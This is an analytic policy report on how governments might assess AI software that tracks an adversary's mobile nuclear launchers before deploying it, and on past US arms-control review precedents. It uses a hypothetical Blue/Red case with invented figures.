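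A secret assessment can still be independent. The Missile Defense Agency called its 2006 exercise a "non-advocate" assessment, and two of the three people who reported on it worked for an outside engineering company. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of NORAD's missile warning system in 1981, after technical errors had made it appear that a large attack was under way. Inspectors general, national laboratories and the cleared staff of congressional committees could also do such work, though a laboratory that had helped build a tool would have to leave its assessment to others.

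Besides a security clearance, reviewers need the raw test results, the freedom to question operators in private, and a budget that the sponsor doesn't control. They should also be able to send a written objection directly to the official who signs off. For the most secret programmes, the sponsor may decide who is allowed to know that the tool exists, and could admit only sympathetic reviewers.

A small standing panel with access to every such programme would remove that power. It would also be well placed to keep the register of tools, because finding a dangerous combination of two secret programmes requires knowing about both. The panel would be a security risk, since a spy on it would learn a great deal. A government might reasonably limit it to five or six members and let them consult specialists without telling the specialists everything.

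Outsiders could still examine the method. Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges states to publish research on AI in nuclear-weapon systems as long as it does not jeopardise national security. A government could publish its list of steps, its rules for stopping and the number of projects it had restricted, without naming any tools. Academic critics could then point out missing steps, but they could not tell whether a test had been done badly.

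### When the software changes

If an assessment takes nine months and developers update the model every three, the model in use at the end will be three versions newer than the one the assessors first examined. Freezing the software would prevent this, but it would also leave known faults in place and give an adversary time to learn how to fool the model.

A practical compromise is to repeat a short set of tests at every update and reserve the full assessment for larger changes. Probasco and colleagues recommend frequent, if not continuous, certification of the units that use decision-support software, with routine logs of how they use it and how well it works. They also want deployment to be reversible. For a tracker, this means keeping the previous version ready so staff can return to it within minutes if the new one fails.

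The short tests are hard to maintain because checking for a 95% detection rate takes 59 suitable images of launchers. If developers see the images after each test, they can train the next version on them, and reusing those images would then test memorization. Four updates a year would therefore require 236 new images, which few armed forces could supply. The testers could instead keep one set secret and tell the developers only whether the model passed, though each result would still reveal a little about the images.

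Average scores can also hide a dangerous change. An updated system might detect more launchers overall but fewer of those under trees, or make more false reports in snow. Testers should therefore set limits for each important condition. If an update greatly improves accuracy, they should reassess how the adversary might react, even though developers would see nothing wrong with the update.

Other triggers, unrelated to the model, include a new data source, a new group of users, a link to another network, a serious incident, or a change in how the adversary bases its missiles. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter to leading indicators, early signs that risk is growing. Suppose the safety case assumes that analysts reject one in ten of the software's reports, but the logs show they now reject one in a hundred. Either the software has improved or the analysts have stopped checking. The assessors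 can find out which by planting a few false reports, and should restrict the tool until they know.

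## How could the findings change a decision to deploy?

An assessment is worth doing only if some possible result would lead a government to deploy the tool differently or not at all. The following hypothetical case illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a state called Red keeps 60 road-mobile nuclear missile launchers at five bases. Its rival, Blue, has software that combines satellite images and drone data to count the launchers at each base and report when any leave. The software can also follow them along the roads. Blue's full assessment found that the software would take about an hour to notice that launchers have left, while its analysts currently take about a day. The software wrongly reports a departure once in every 10,000 checks. Specialists on Red think its leaders have long assumed that satellites count their launchers at base, but would be alarmed to learn that Blue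 could follow them on the road.

### Five choices

| Choice | Benefit to Blue | Error risk | Red's likely reaction | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | Early notice of departures, and live positions for strike planners | High, because a false position can reach a weapon | More missiles, or launch on warning | Either side strikes early in a crisis |
| Deploy with limits | Early notice, and some tracking on the road | Moderate | Depends on whether Red believes the limits | Blue drops the limits under pressure |
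| Deploy for warning only | Early notice, but no tracking beyond the bases | Lower, though a false departure could still alarm leaders | Mild, if Red believes that tracking stops at the gate | Blue misreads a real departure |
| Delay for a year | None in the first year | Analysts' present errors | Little, unless Red learns of the project | A false alarm that the software would have exposed |
| Reject | None | Analysts' present errors | Little, though Red may suspect that Blue kept the software | Late or missed warning |

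Even perfect software would leave Blue with the residual risk in the third row. Bracken points out that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so would make any crisis far more dangerous. But a state might send out a few launchers, perhaps unarmed, to show resolve, and might want its rival to see them. Blue could not tell from a prompt and accurate report that eight launchers have left whether Red is fully dispersing its missiles or showing resolve.

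### Which assumptions change the ranking?

Suppose the benefits of full deployment are worth 1,000 expected lives a year, those of limited deployment 800 and those of warning only 600. The expected losses from mistakes by the software and its users are 200, 80 and 50 lives a year respectively. If Red reacts badly, for example by adopting launch on warning, the expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, equivalent to a one-in-20,000 chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people. The specialists put the chance of such a reaction at 30% for full deployment, 15% for limited deployment and 5% for warning only. The value of the warning-only version is 600 − 50 − (0.05 × 5,000) = 300 lives a year.

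The first row of the table gives the results for these figures, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. The delay column shows the average over ten years if Blue gains nothing in the first year and then makes the best choice.

| Assumption | Full | Limits | Warning only | Delay | Reject | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red believes Blue's limits | −700 | −30 | 300 | 270 | 0 | Warning only |
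| Red minds limited tracking no more than base monitoring | −700 | 470 | 300 | 423 | 0 | Limits |
| Red disbelieves the limits and assumes full tracking | −700 | −780 | −950 | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| Red hardly reacts to any version (2% chance) | 700 | 620 | 450 | 630 | 0 | Full |
| Extra analysts could supply 450 of the benefit | −1,150 | −480 | −150 | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| The first and third rows are equally likely, and a year's study would reveal which is true | −700 | −405 | −325 | 135 | 0 | Delay |

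The decision depends more on Red's beliefs than on Blue's own errors. In the first row, errors in the warning-only version would have to cause seven times as many deaths before rejection became the better choice. But if Red assumes the worst whatever Blue does, the warning-only version drops from first to last, because Blue gives up most of the tool's benefits without reassuring Red.

These figures also depend on whether countermeasures defeat tracking. Experts disagree about this, and the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* notes that this is partly why they give very different advice on whether the United States should seek a damage-limitation capability. If countermeasures work, the tracker is worth less to Blue, so the gains in the table shrink. The losses also shrink, but only if Red trusts its countermeasures enough to fear the tracker less.

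### What each limit would do, and what it would cost

Keeping drones away from the bases reduces the chance that Red shoots one down or mistakes it for the start of an attack. Blue could program its drones to turn back 100 kilometres from any missile base, and leave closer observation to satellites. North and South Korea agreed on similar limits in 2018, with no-fly zones along their border for planes and helicopters, crewed or not. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the zones were meant to make accidental conflict less likely, but some observers complained that they eroded South Korea's considerable advantage in surveillance. Asia Business Daily reports that South Korean drones near the border could identify 713 targets before the agreement, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the National Assembly in 2019 that this ability had fallen by 44%, which would leave about 400. Blue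 might lose less information about the bases themselves, which are large and easy to see from orbit, but more about the surrounding forests.

Less frequent tracking makes a disarming strike harder, because launchers move between sightings. Horowitz and colleagues describe an argument that satellite passes 24 minutes apart, combined with drones, could track mobile launchers in real time even if their crews tried to hide them. At 30 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres after 24 minutes, and of about 100,000 square kilometres after six hours. Checking less often also reduces false alarms. Hourly checks of five bases would produce about four false reports of a departure a year, while four checks a day would produce one every 16 months. But Blue might learn of a real departure up to six hours late.

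This limit has to cover all of Blue's sensors together. A satellite that passes only every six hours won't reassure Red if phone tracking fills the gaps between passes.

Delaying the release of locations would have a similar effect on targeting, but would let Blue keep collecting data. The US company Planet Labs, whose images are usually available within a few hours, used such a delay during the 2026 war with Iran. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that in March the company delayed images of the Middle East by 96 hours, and then by two weeks, to keep adversaries from using them to target allied forces and civilians. By 6 April it was withholding them from the public indefinitely at the US government's request, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). In Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends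 satellite blackout over Middle East*, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis says the usual delays of 24 or 48 hours were never meant for a conflict lasting weeks or months.

A 48-hour delay would protect a launcher that keeps moving, but would do much less for one that keeps returning to the same clearing. Planet's delay also exempted authorised government clients, according to *Planet Labs Restrict Satellite Imagery Access of Iranian Misuse in Ongoing Conflict*, a post by OnGeo Intelligence, a company that sells satellite images. Such an exemption would defeat the purpose in Blue's case, because the delay must apply above all to the people who have missiles.

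Delaying images can also prevent useful checking. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that CNN published satellite images of a command post in Kuwait before the Pentagon gave details of the Iranian drone strike that had killed six US service members there. If Blue delayed its images for everyone, outside analysts would be slower to notice a false report.

Separating the monitoring unit from strike planning reduces the risk that Blue attacks because of a false report or is tempted by an accurate one to strike first. The unit would report "eight launchers absent" without coordinates, and would have no data link to the officers who aim weapons. However, if Red began firing conventional missiles from the same launchers, Blue's planners would have to find them from scratch. The sensors would be harder to separate. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* concludes that states cannot rely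 mainly on disentangling nuclear from conventional systems, because the same sensors and software serve both and operators can move them from one platform to another. Blue can separate its staff and networks, but Red would see no change in the satellite overhead.

Confirmation by independent sources protects against error. Before a report of a departure reached Blue's leaders, it would need support from a source that did not share the software's images, maps or training data, such as intercepted radio traffic. Confirmation takes time, and Blue would miss some real departures when Red's crews kept off the radio. A person who has only read the software's summary is not an independent source. Defense One quotes a warning that experienced analysts may stop using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions, and cites a Princeton paper that found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence.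 Confirmation does nothing to reassure Red, and any extra sensors it requires may alarm Red further.

Blue could adopt stricter rules for crises, when a mistake or provocation could do the most harm. Besides turning off forecasts of departures, it might require a minister's approval for each drone flight. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* predicts that leaders will impose such limits on intrusive or secret tools, and recommends that autonomous systems be able to adapt to them. It also warns that leaders may start to micromanage, and that tensions with operators could grow because the two groups need different information. Blue should announce the rules in peacetime. If its drones suddenly disappeared during a crisis, Red might think Blue was clearing the area for an attack.

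### Would Red believe it?

Red can observe some of the limits on drones and satellites, but not those on software. Bracken notes that spies, defectors and hackers can reveal something about such systems. But Blue could reverse a software limit in minutes, because a model that counts launchers at a base can already recognise them on a road. An inspection would not show what Blue installed the next day.

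Limits on hardware are more convincing than limits on software. If tracking launchers by radar takes 50 or more satellites, as MacDonald estimated, then a state with 15 cannot do it with those satellites alone, whatever its software. Red can count satellites and watch for new launches, and adding 35 would take Blue a long time. Blue could also station its drones too far away to reach the areas where Red's launchers patrol. Blue would give up more with these limits than with a software setting, because it would also lose the satellites and drones for other work.

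They also cover only what Blue owns. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that neither Planet nor the United States has a monopoly on satellite images. Red would have to consider what Blue could buy or get from allies.

The Korean no-fly zones are useful evidence because both sides could see whether aircraft stayed out of them. In 2023, the day after North Korea launched a reconnaissance satellite, South Korea suspended the restriction "until mutual trust between South and North Korea is restored" (Asia Business Daily's *Partial Suspension of Military Agreement Effectiveness Starting Today at 3 PM*). This let it resume surveillance near the border, according to The Standard's *South Korea to restore pact curbing military activity on North Korean border*. A government can therefore drop a visible limit almost as quickly as it can change a software setting.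 But South Korea notified the North, which could then watch for the flights, whereas Red would get no such warning if Blue changed its software.

South Korea's current government wants to restore the agreement, and Blue would probably face the same difficulties. Allies may refuse to cooperate. As of February 2026, the United States, which flies its own reconnaissance aircraft from South Korea, had not agreed to a new no-fly zone, according to Financial News' *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026). The South Korean military also plans "supplementary measures" to maintain its readiness, New Kerala reports. This is sensible, but if a state replaces its drones with other sensors that collect the same information, its rival has little reason to feel safer. Private citizens can also break the rules. Three South Korean civilians flew drones into North Korea four times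 between September 2025 and January 2026, and two of the drones crashed there (Asia News Network's *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*).

Advance notice of flights would at least prevent some misunderstandings. In July 2026, a US military drone flew over the border region during exercises with South Korea, and residents evacuated as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *U.S. military drone flies over inter-Korean border area, prompts civilian evacuation* (2026). Since a drone can alarm people on its own side of a border, Blue should not assume that Red's radar operators would stay calm if one arrived unannounced.

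Su and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on military AI that gives them an advantage, so they suggest rules about behaviour instead. The precedents they draw on include a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea, a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, and a 2014 code for unplanned encounters between ships. They also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. Blue could use a hotline to explain that a drone had lost its way, but Red would have to trust that explanation.

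A declared policy has the same weakness. Blue could publicly promise never to track Red's launchers beyond their bases. Officials might refuse to help break the promise, and a whistleblower or a leak could embarrass Blue by exposing a breach. The promise would carry some weight, but probably not enough to reassure a government that fears for its nuclear forces. In the worked example, Blue should make the promise and also keep its satellites too few and its drones too distant for continuous tracking. If it is unwilling to do that, it should plan for Red to disbelieve the promise, and rejecting the deployment may then be the better choice.

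### What if disclosure gives too much away?

Military officials often object that an adversary can exploit whatever they reveal. If Blue announced that its software often missed launchers under trees, Red would park more of them there. A map of drone exclusion zones would show Red which bases Blue had found and, by omission, which it hadn't. Even a promise not to track launchers could suggest that Blue was able to track them.

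The objection is strongest against disclosing how well the software works, which Blue has little need to do. Blue can disclose the number of its satellites, the range of its drones and the notice it will give before flights, while keeping its error rates secret. It can also draw the exclusion zones around whole regions instead of individual bases. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* recommends designing surveillance tools so that their owners can reveal them or share their findings when a crisis requires it. That is easier if officials decide beforehand which facts they could release.

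Some disclosures would help Red hide its launchers. Red would then have less reason to fear a first strike, but Blue would get less warning of one by Red. Whether to disclose depends on whose deterrent Blue is trying to protect.

### Protecting Red's confidence, or Blue's own deterrent

Making fewer satellite passes, keeping drones at a distance and delaying location data protect Red's confidence that its missiles would survive. Blue can avoid relying on a tool that Red can fool by confirming its findings independently, securing its training data and testing it against deception. Blue also has to protect its own forces from reconnaissance by others. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Chinese firms used AI to publish details of US troop and equipment movements during the Iran war. Su and colleagues mention a Chinese radar satellite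 that took images of a US naval base in Norfolk, Virginia, and is believed to carry AI processors for identifying targets.

Keeping the software away from strike planners serves both aims. So does a quick check that exposes a false alarm. Other measures, like making the software more accurate, help one deterrent and harm the other:

- A second sensor reduces Blue's errors but means that another device is watching Red.
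- Secrecy makes the software harder to fool, but leaves Red guessing about what it can do.
- Restraint may calm Red but worry allies who expect Blue to destroy Red's missiles in a war.

How serious these conflicts are depends on what Blue needs for its own deterrent. If Blue relies on hidden submarines that could retaliate against cities or fixed military sites, it does not need to know where Red's launchers are, so it can accept considerable restraint. If it has promised its allies that it would limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying Red's missiles, restraint weakens that promise. Blue's leaders then have to decide whether restraint or the promise matters more, and the head of the reconnaissance programme should not make that decision for them by choosing a software setting.

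### When should Blue suspend the system?

If Blue deploys the software with limits, then before officials come to depend on it, Blue should decide which events would stop all or part of the operation.

| Event | What Blue suspends | What would justify a restart |
|---|---|---|
| An officer gives orders based on a report that no independent source has confirmed | Reports to anyone outside the monitoring unit | Reviewers find out how the report avoided the check |
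| Analysts accept more than two of 20 planted false reports | Automatic alerts | Analysts pass a new trial |
| Launcher coordinates appear on a strike-planning network | All tracking beyond the bases | Inspectors find and remove the link |
| A drone enters an exclusion zone | All drone flights near Red | Blue explains the flight to Red and corrects the fault |
| Blue finds signs of tampering or successful deception | Reports that depend on the affected data or model | The software passes tests on data that Red could not have altered |
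| Red begins to keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime | Tracking beyond the bases, if leaders agree | Leaders review the decision to deploy |

The first event resembles the US military's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. Nobody boarded the ship, but a near miss like that should be enough to justify a suspension.

The last event, Red joining warheads to its dispersed missiles, needs more judgement. Bracken describes this as another threshold that would make a crisis more dangerous, and expects modern sensors to become better at detecting it. But Red might take this step for reasons unrelated to Blue's software, and an automatic suspension would let Red turn off Blue's tracking whenever it liked. Blue's leaders should therefore decide for themselves whether to suspend tracking, with advice from specialists on Red.

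In most of these cases, Blue should keep counting launchers at the bases, if necessary with human analysts alone, because leaders who suddenly lost all sight of Red's missiles in a crisis might assume the worst. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, major AI companies promised a shutdown mechanism for models with intolerable risks. Su and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could serve as a fail-safe for nuclear systems. Someone outside the reconnaissance programme should control the shutdown mechanism. The monitoring unit should also work without the software one day a month, so that its analysts can still do the job when someone turns it off.

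## Have governments required comparable analysis before, and did it work?

The United States has tried at least three times to make officials analyse how nuclear weapons and related systems affect the risk of war. From the mid-1970s Congress required "arms control impact statements" with the defence budget, but these hardly ever changed a programme. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced three criteria for missile defences, which shaped decades of debate but may never have determined whether a system was deployed. A review of US nuclear weapons in the early 1990s led to coded locks on missile submarines. None of these was a full cost-benefit analysis, and only the impact statements dealt directly with surveillance.

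### Arms control impact statements

Congress created the requirement in November 1975 because it doubted that officials took arms control seriously when they planned weapons. It also wanted to strengthen the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a US agency that advised the president on the subject. The law covered:

- all programmes for nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them;
- any other arms programme that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year;
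- any other weapons system or technology that the National Security Council, on the advice of ACDA's director, thought could significantly affect arms control.

Each request for money had to include "a complete statement" of the programme's impact on arms control policy and negotiations. The law did not define "complete", and it barred the courts from enforcing the requirement.

*Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), gives the fullest account of the early years. An ACDA official estimated that about 70 programmes needed statements in the first year. Congress received 16 in August 1976, after it had authorised that year's defence budget. Most were a single paragraph long and overwhelmingly favourable. In January 1977 Congress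 received 26 more, along with a list of 76 programmes that officials said had no obvious impact on arms control. The Congressional Research Service thought roughly half of these also needed statements.

Several of the 76 programmes were for reconnaissance or warning, including AWACS radar aircraft, P-3C submarine-hunting aircraft, reconnaissance drones, and the Defense Support Program, whose satellites watched for missile launches. Officials dismissed each one in a sentence or two. They also applied the law only to the Defense Department and the agency that built nuclear warheads, so a spy satellite run by the Central Intelligence Agency would not have needed a statement.

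The agencies agreed on only three questions: how a programme affected negotiations, whether it was consistent with US policy, and whether it complied with existing agreements. A modern system for tracking launchers could pass all three, because none of them concerns what the other side would fear. ACDA had drafted better questions, including whether a programme would make a crisis more stable, but never formally adopted them.

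In the first year, the agencies that wanted the money drafted the statements, and they had good reason to write as little as possible because they feared that critics would use any admission against them. One defence official complained that Congress had asked them to "shoot ourselves in the foot". ACDA did not want to write the statements itself because it depended on those agencies for information. Even so, the requirement seems to have made it harder for ACDA to get information. According to one ACDA official, defence officials who used to answer questions by telephone now insisted on meetings, and sometimes let ACDA's analysts read documents only if they took no notes. The second set of statements took ACDA 6,400 staff-hours, or about 250 hours each, and much of that time went on arguing about what the law meant.

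A more independent author might not have improved the statements much. Staats compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the statements Congress received. ACDA's versions were longer but contained little more analysis, and they would have added criticisms in only a few cases. ACDA might have written more for Congress than it did for its own director, but the comparison suggests that the assessors lacked a method as well as independence.

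The government then tried to fix the process. ACDA took over most of the drafting, and in 1978 Congress extended the law to "technology with potential military application" and let agencies assess related programmes together. But GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found that the statements covered only about half of the 300 budget items that met the criteria that year. ACDA had left out some items as insignificant and overlooked others, partly because it had worked from the previous year's budget documents.

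### Better statements, same decisions

The statements did become more candid. In March 1979 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed extracts from the latest set in *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs*, and called the statements "more and more interesting and useful". One statement concerned the MX, a large new missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Officials wrote that MX and two related improvements could put many Soviet silos at risk by 1990, and that this "might have destabilizing effects and a negative arms control impact". But the administration had decided the month before to begin full-scale development of the missile, without knowing how it would be based.

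The same set included the closest precedent for an assessment of AI reconnaissance, which covered SOSUS, the US Navy's network of seabed microphones. Officials acknowledged that a "large fraction" of the Soviet submarine force had been exposed to detection and tracking. They argued that SOSUS would not by itself weaken Soviet confidence in missile submarines, because detecting a submarine did not guarantee that the Navy could identify it, fix its position or hit it, and because the Soviet Union was still interested in maintaining a modern missile submarine force. They also conceded that Soviet fears for these submarines might affect arms control talks.

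This statement at least considered what the adversary would think, which many recent proposals for assessing AI do not. But continued investment was poor evidence of Soviet confidence, because a state that fears for its submarines may well build more modern ones, and the Soviet Union did make its submarines quieter. By considering SOSUS "by itself", the statement also left out the forces that SOSUS guided. Attack submarines and P-3C aircraft could use a rough position to mount an attack, yet officials had put both on the 1977 list of programmes with no obvious impact. Anyone reading the statements separately would have missed what the three could do together.

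The public could check little of this. Officials deleted the key figures from the MX statement, and they deleted so much of the space defence statement that FAS found it largely unreadable.

*Un-Repeal*, a later legal study by Koplow, calls the process a "conspicuous failure" that consumed immense effort and hardly ever changed an outcome, even though Koplow wants to revive the statements in a modified form. Congress ended them in 1994, when ACDA itself was in trouble. In *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future*, a Senate speech calling for the agency's abolition, Hatch (1994) quoted the agency's inspector general's finding that cabinet secretaries and national security advisers had come to dominate arms control. President Clinton (1994) wrote in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* that he had decided to "strengthen and revitalize" the agency instead. Even lawmakers who wanted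 a stronger agency did not save the statements, because the law that kept ACDA alive also removed its duty to assess programmes, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US law. The surviving section of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give the Secretary of State information about such programmes, but not to analyse their impact.

### The Nitze criteria

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out three tests for deploying them in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, reported by Time. The defences had to be effective. They also had to be able to survive an attack, because defences that an enemy could easily destroy would be "tempting targets for a first strike". Finally, they had to be "cost-effective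 at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to cost less than adding the offence needed to defeat it. If the technologies failed these tests, Nitze said, "we are not about to deploy them".

Suppose an extra Soviet warhead costs $10 million, and the United States needs $8 million of extra interceptors to stop it. If the Soviet Union spends $1 billion on 100 more warheads, the United States can stop them for $800 million. The defence passes the cost test, and the Soviet Union has little reason to build more. The test counts only the cost of further additions on each side, so it excludes what the United States has already spent on radars and command centres.

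Now suppose each new warhead travels with four $500,000 decoys that the interceptors can't distinguish from it. The Soviet Union pays $12 million for the five objects, and the United States pays $40 million to shoot at all of them. The defence fails the cost test, and each Soviet addition widens the gap. If better sensors could pick out the warhead every time, the United States would again pay only $8 million and the defence would pass. The result depends almost entirely on how well the decoys work, which neither side can be sure of before a war.

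People who applied the test to the real programme therefore reached opposite conclusions. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quoted a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defences. The foundation, which supported the programme, argued that most countermeasures would cost more and probably work less well than critics claimed.

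Nitze's motives were also in dispute. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, explains that Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz needed criteria for deployment to secure deep cuts in nuclear forces. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, some White House and Pentagon officials suspected Nitze of trying to trade the programme away for an arms agreement. Supporters of a weapon may treat any clear criteria for deploying it as an attack on the weapon, whoever proposes them.

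The criteria influenced the argument. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow 2022), which questions the cost test, describes them as central to the US debate on homeland missile defence since 1985. Their influence on deployment is much harder to show. The Reagan administration never had a system ready to deploy, so it never had to decide whether to hold back a working one that failed its tests. The United States has since fielded a limited homeland defence while experts were still arguing about the cost test. This suggests that the criteria did not bind officials, though it does not prove that officials ignored them.

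The survivability test would suit AI reconnaissance well, since satellites that an adversary can easily destroy may invite an early attack. Nitze's cost test would have to be used differently, because it would show whether a launcher tracker was worth its price but not whether it was safe. A tracker fails the test if the watched state can add decoys more cheaply than the tracker's owner can see through them. It is then a poor purchase, but the watched state can restore its own security by hiding its launchers. If the tracker passes, hiding is no longer economical, and the watched state may turn to launch on warning instead.

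### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review examines a state's own weapons and command systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney set up the best-known review, which was chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, and reported in 1992. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes three working groups and five study groups, which heard from authorities outside government, used red teams and considered dissenting views.

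The questions the committee had to answer included whether the United States should put coded locks on its nuclear weapons at sea and whether it should fit every nuclear weapon with a device that could destroy it after launch. The committee also looked for ways to reduce the risk of war from misinterpretation, miscalculation or an "unexpected technological breakthrough", a category that could include AI reconnaissance.

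The locks are the clearest success in any of the three cases. NTI finds "compelling evidence" that the Pentagon carried out this recommendation, and according to secondary sources, it finished adding the locks to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Very little is public about the destruct devices. Several of the committee's ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, but the committee was still at work then, so either could have influenced the other. Most of the findings are still secret, including everything on reducing risk with China.

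The review had advantages that an assessment of AI reconnaissance would lack. The Cold War was ending, and both superpowers were already cutting their arsenals. A lock also protects a country without weakening its deterrent, provided that the codes arrive when needed, and the United States could install one without persuading anyone abroad. A government that limits AI that tracks missile launchers gives up a military advantage, and it gets the full benefit only if its rival believes the limit is real.

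In the early 2020s Congress ordered another independent review of US nuclear weapons and command systems. Its findings do not appear to be public, so it adds little evidence about whether such reviews work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that keeping a human in control of nuclear decisions is not enough if that person relies on AI-generated assessments or has no time to question them. The reviews would therefore also have to cover uses outside command systems, such as intelligence analysis and targeting. NTI also warns that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

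Such a review could catch an error like the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo. It would be less likely to catch the danger from a tracker that works well, because fail-safe reviews aim to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. "Inadvertent" could include a war that begins because a rival fears for its missiles, but the reviewers' instructions would have to make that explicit. NTI also proposes periodic reviews, which would examine many tools only after they were in use.

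### Does analysis only justify decisions already made?

A sceptic could find plenty of support in this record. Officials told Staats that by the time a weapon reached advanced development, they had already fully considered its effect on arms control. They meant this as a defence, but it implies that the statements came after the decision. In 1984 Congress required a presidential report on whether to keep buying the MX missile. *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* concluded that the missile was "essential to national security" and that the existing plan for 100 of them should go ahead. But Congress later used its control over money to cap the deployment at 50.

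Analysis of a treaty can fail in the same way. The Senate's resolution of ratification for the START agreement on nuclear arms cuts called for an assessment of the net military benefits of arms control. The executive branch focused on smaller issues and never carried out the assessment, according to the *Presidential Report to the Congress* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

The submarine locks are evidence against the strongest form of this view, because a review recommended a specific change and the Pentagon made it. Even a document written to defend a decision can be useful, because critics can check its reasoning. The SOSUS statement, for example, gave its reasons clearly enough for readers to see where they were weak.

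Three cases are too few to show how often such analysis works. All are American, none concerned software, and people remember them partly because they failed or succeeded so clearly. They also reveal little about projects that officials changed or dropped to avoid writing an awkward statement. A process that rarely stops a programme isn't necessarily broken, since if one programme in 20 deserved to be stopped, we would expect 26 honest statements to stop only one or two. The stronger evidence against the impact statements is that so many were late, missing or only a paragraph long.

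### What makes a precondition effective

| | Impact statements | Nitze criteria | 1992 fail-safe review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | With the yearly budget request, often too late | Before the technology was ready | After the weapons were in service |
| Independence | Low at first, when sponsors wrote the drafts | Low, since the administration would judge its own programme | Higher, with outside experts, red teams and dissents |
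| Access to secrets | A legal right that agencies resisted | Open to officials, but not to most critics | Apparently broad, with most findings still secret |
| Clear standard | None | Yes, but with disputed numbers | Specific questions, but no pass mark |
| Power to stop a programme | None | A public pledge | None, as it was advisory |

No case combined all five features. The 1992 review had some effect even though it could not stop a programme, probably because the defence secretary had asked for it and could act on the answer. ACDA had to assess agencies that had not asked for its opinion and could withhold the information it needed. An assessor of AI reconnaissance would more often be in ACDA's position, so it would need a right of access to information that the sponsor could not negotiate away.

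Nitze set the tests before officials had a finished system to defend. Setting early limits on software that tracks missile launchers would help only if an assessor checked the finished software against those limits before deployment.

The rule also needs a trigger that suits software. Staats reported officials' complaints that the dollar thresholds caught replenishment of ordinary ammunition but could miss cheap weapons with serious effects. The thresholds could also tempt sponsors to split a programme into smaller pieces. A recognition model that costs $5 million to retrain would fall far below the threshold of $50 million a year, even if it provided the last capability needed to attack mobile missiles. A trigger based on what the software can observe and who receives its output would be harder to avoid.

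Enforcement is the largest difference between arms control impact statements and the environmental ones that inspired them. Koplow notes that environmental impact statements quickly took hold and spread around the world. US courts can halt a project whose environmental statement is inadequate, but the arms control law ruled this out. Judges would be poorly placed to assess a secret tracking system, and public lawsuits could expose it. Congress could instead withhold the money for deployment until an independent reviewer had certified that the assessment was complete, so officials who submitted only a paragraph, or submitted their assessment late, would delay their own programme.

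## What do governments require now, and would a stricter rule survive competition?

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to require officials to assess how AI reconnaissance would affect an adversary's nuclear deterrent before deploying the technology. The United States requires testing and senior approval for some autonomous weapons, but those rules mostly don't cover software used only for surveillance. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but a military could use AI to track all of a rival's launchers without breaking that promise. In 2026, US policy moved further away from preconditions for deployment, partly because officials want to stay ahead of rivals.

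### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US rule closest to a precondition is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops use them. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that testers have tried it against realistic countermeasures.

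The launcher-spotting software falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. If the Pentagon connected the software to a missile, the directive would apply, but the three officials' approval probably would not be required. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target, even if software finds, tracks and prioritises the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and a legal review but not the three officials' approval.

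The senior review would also miss the main danger from an accurate tracker, which is that a rival may fear for its deterrent. Reviewers look for failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. An accurate tracker can cause that fear without failing in this way, and none of the approval criteria concerns an adversary's confidence in its deterrent.

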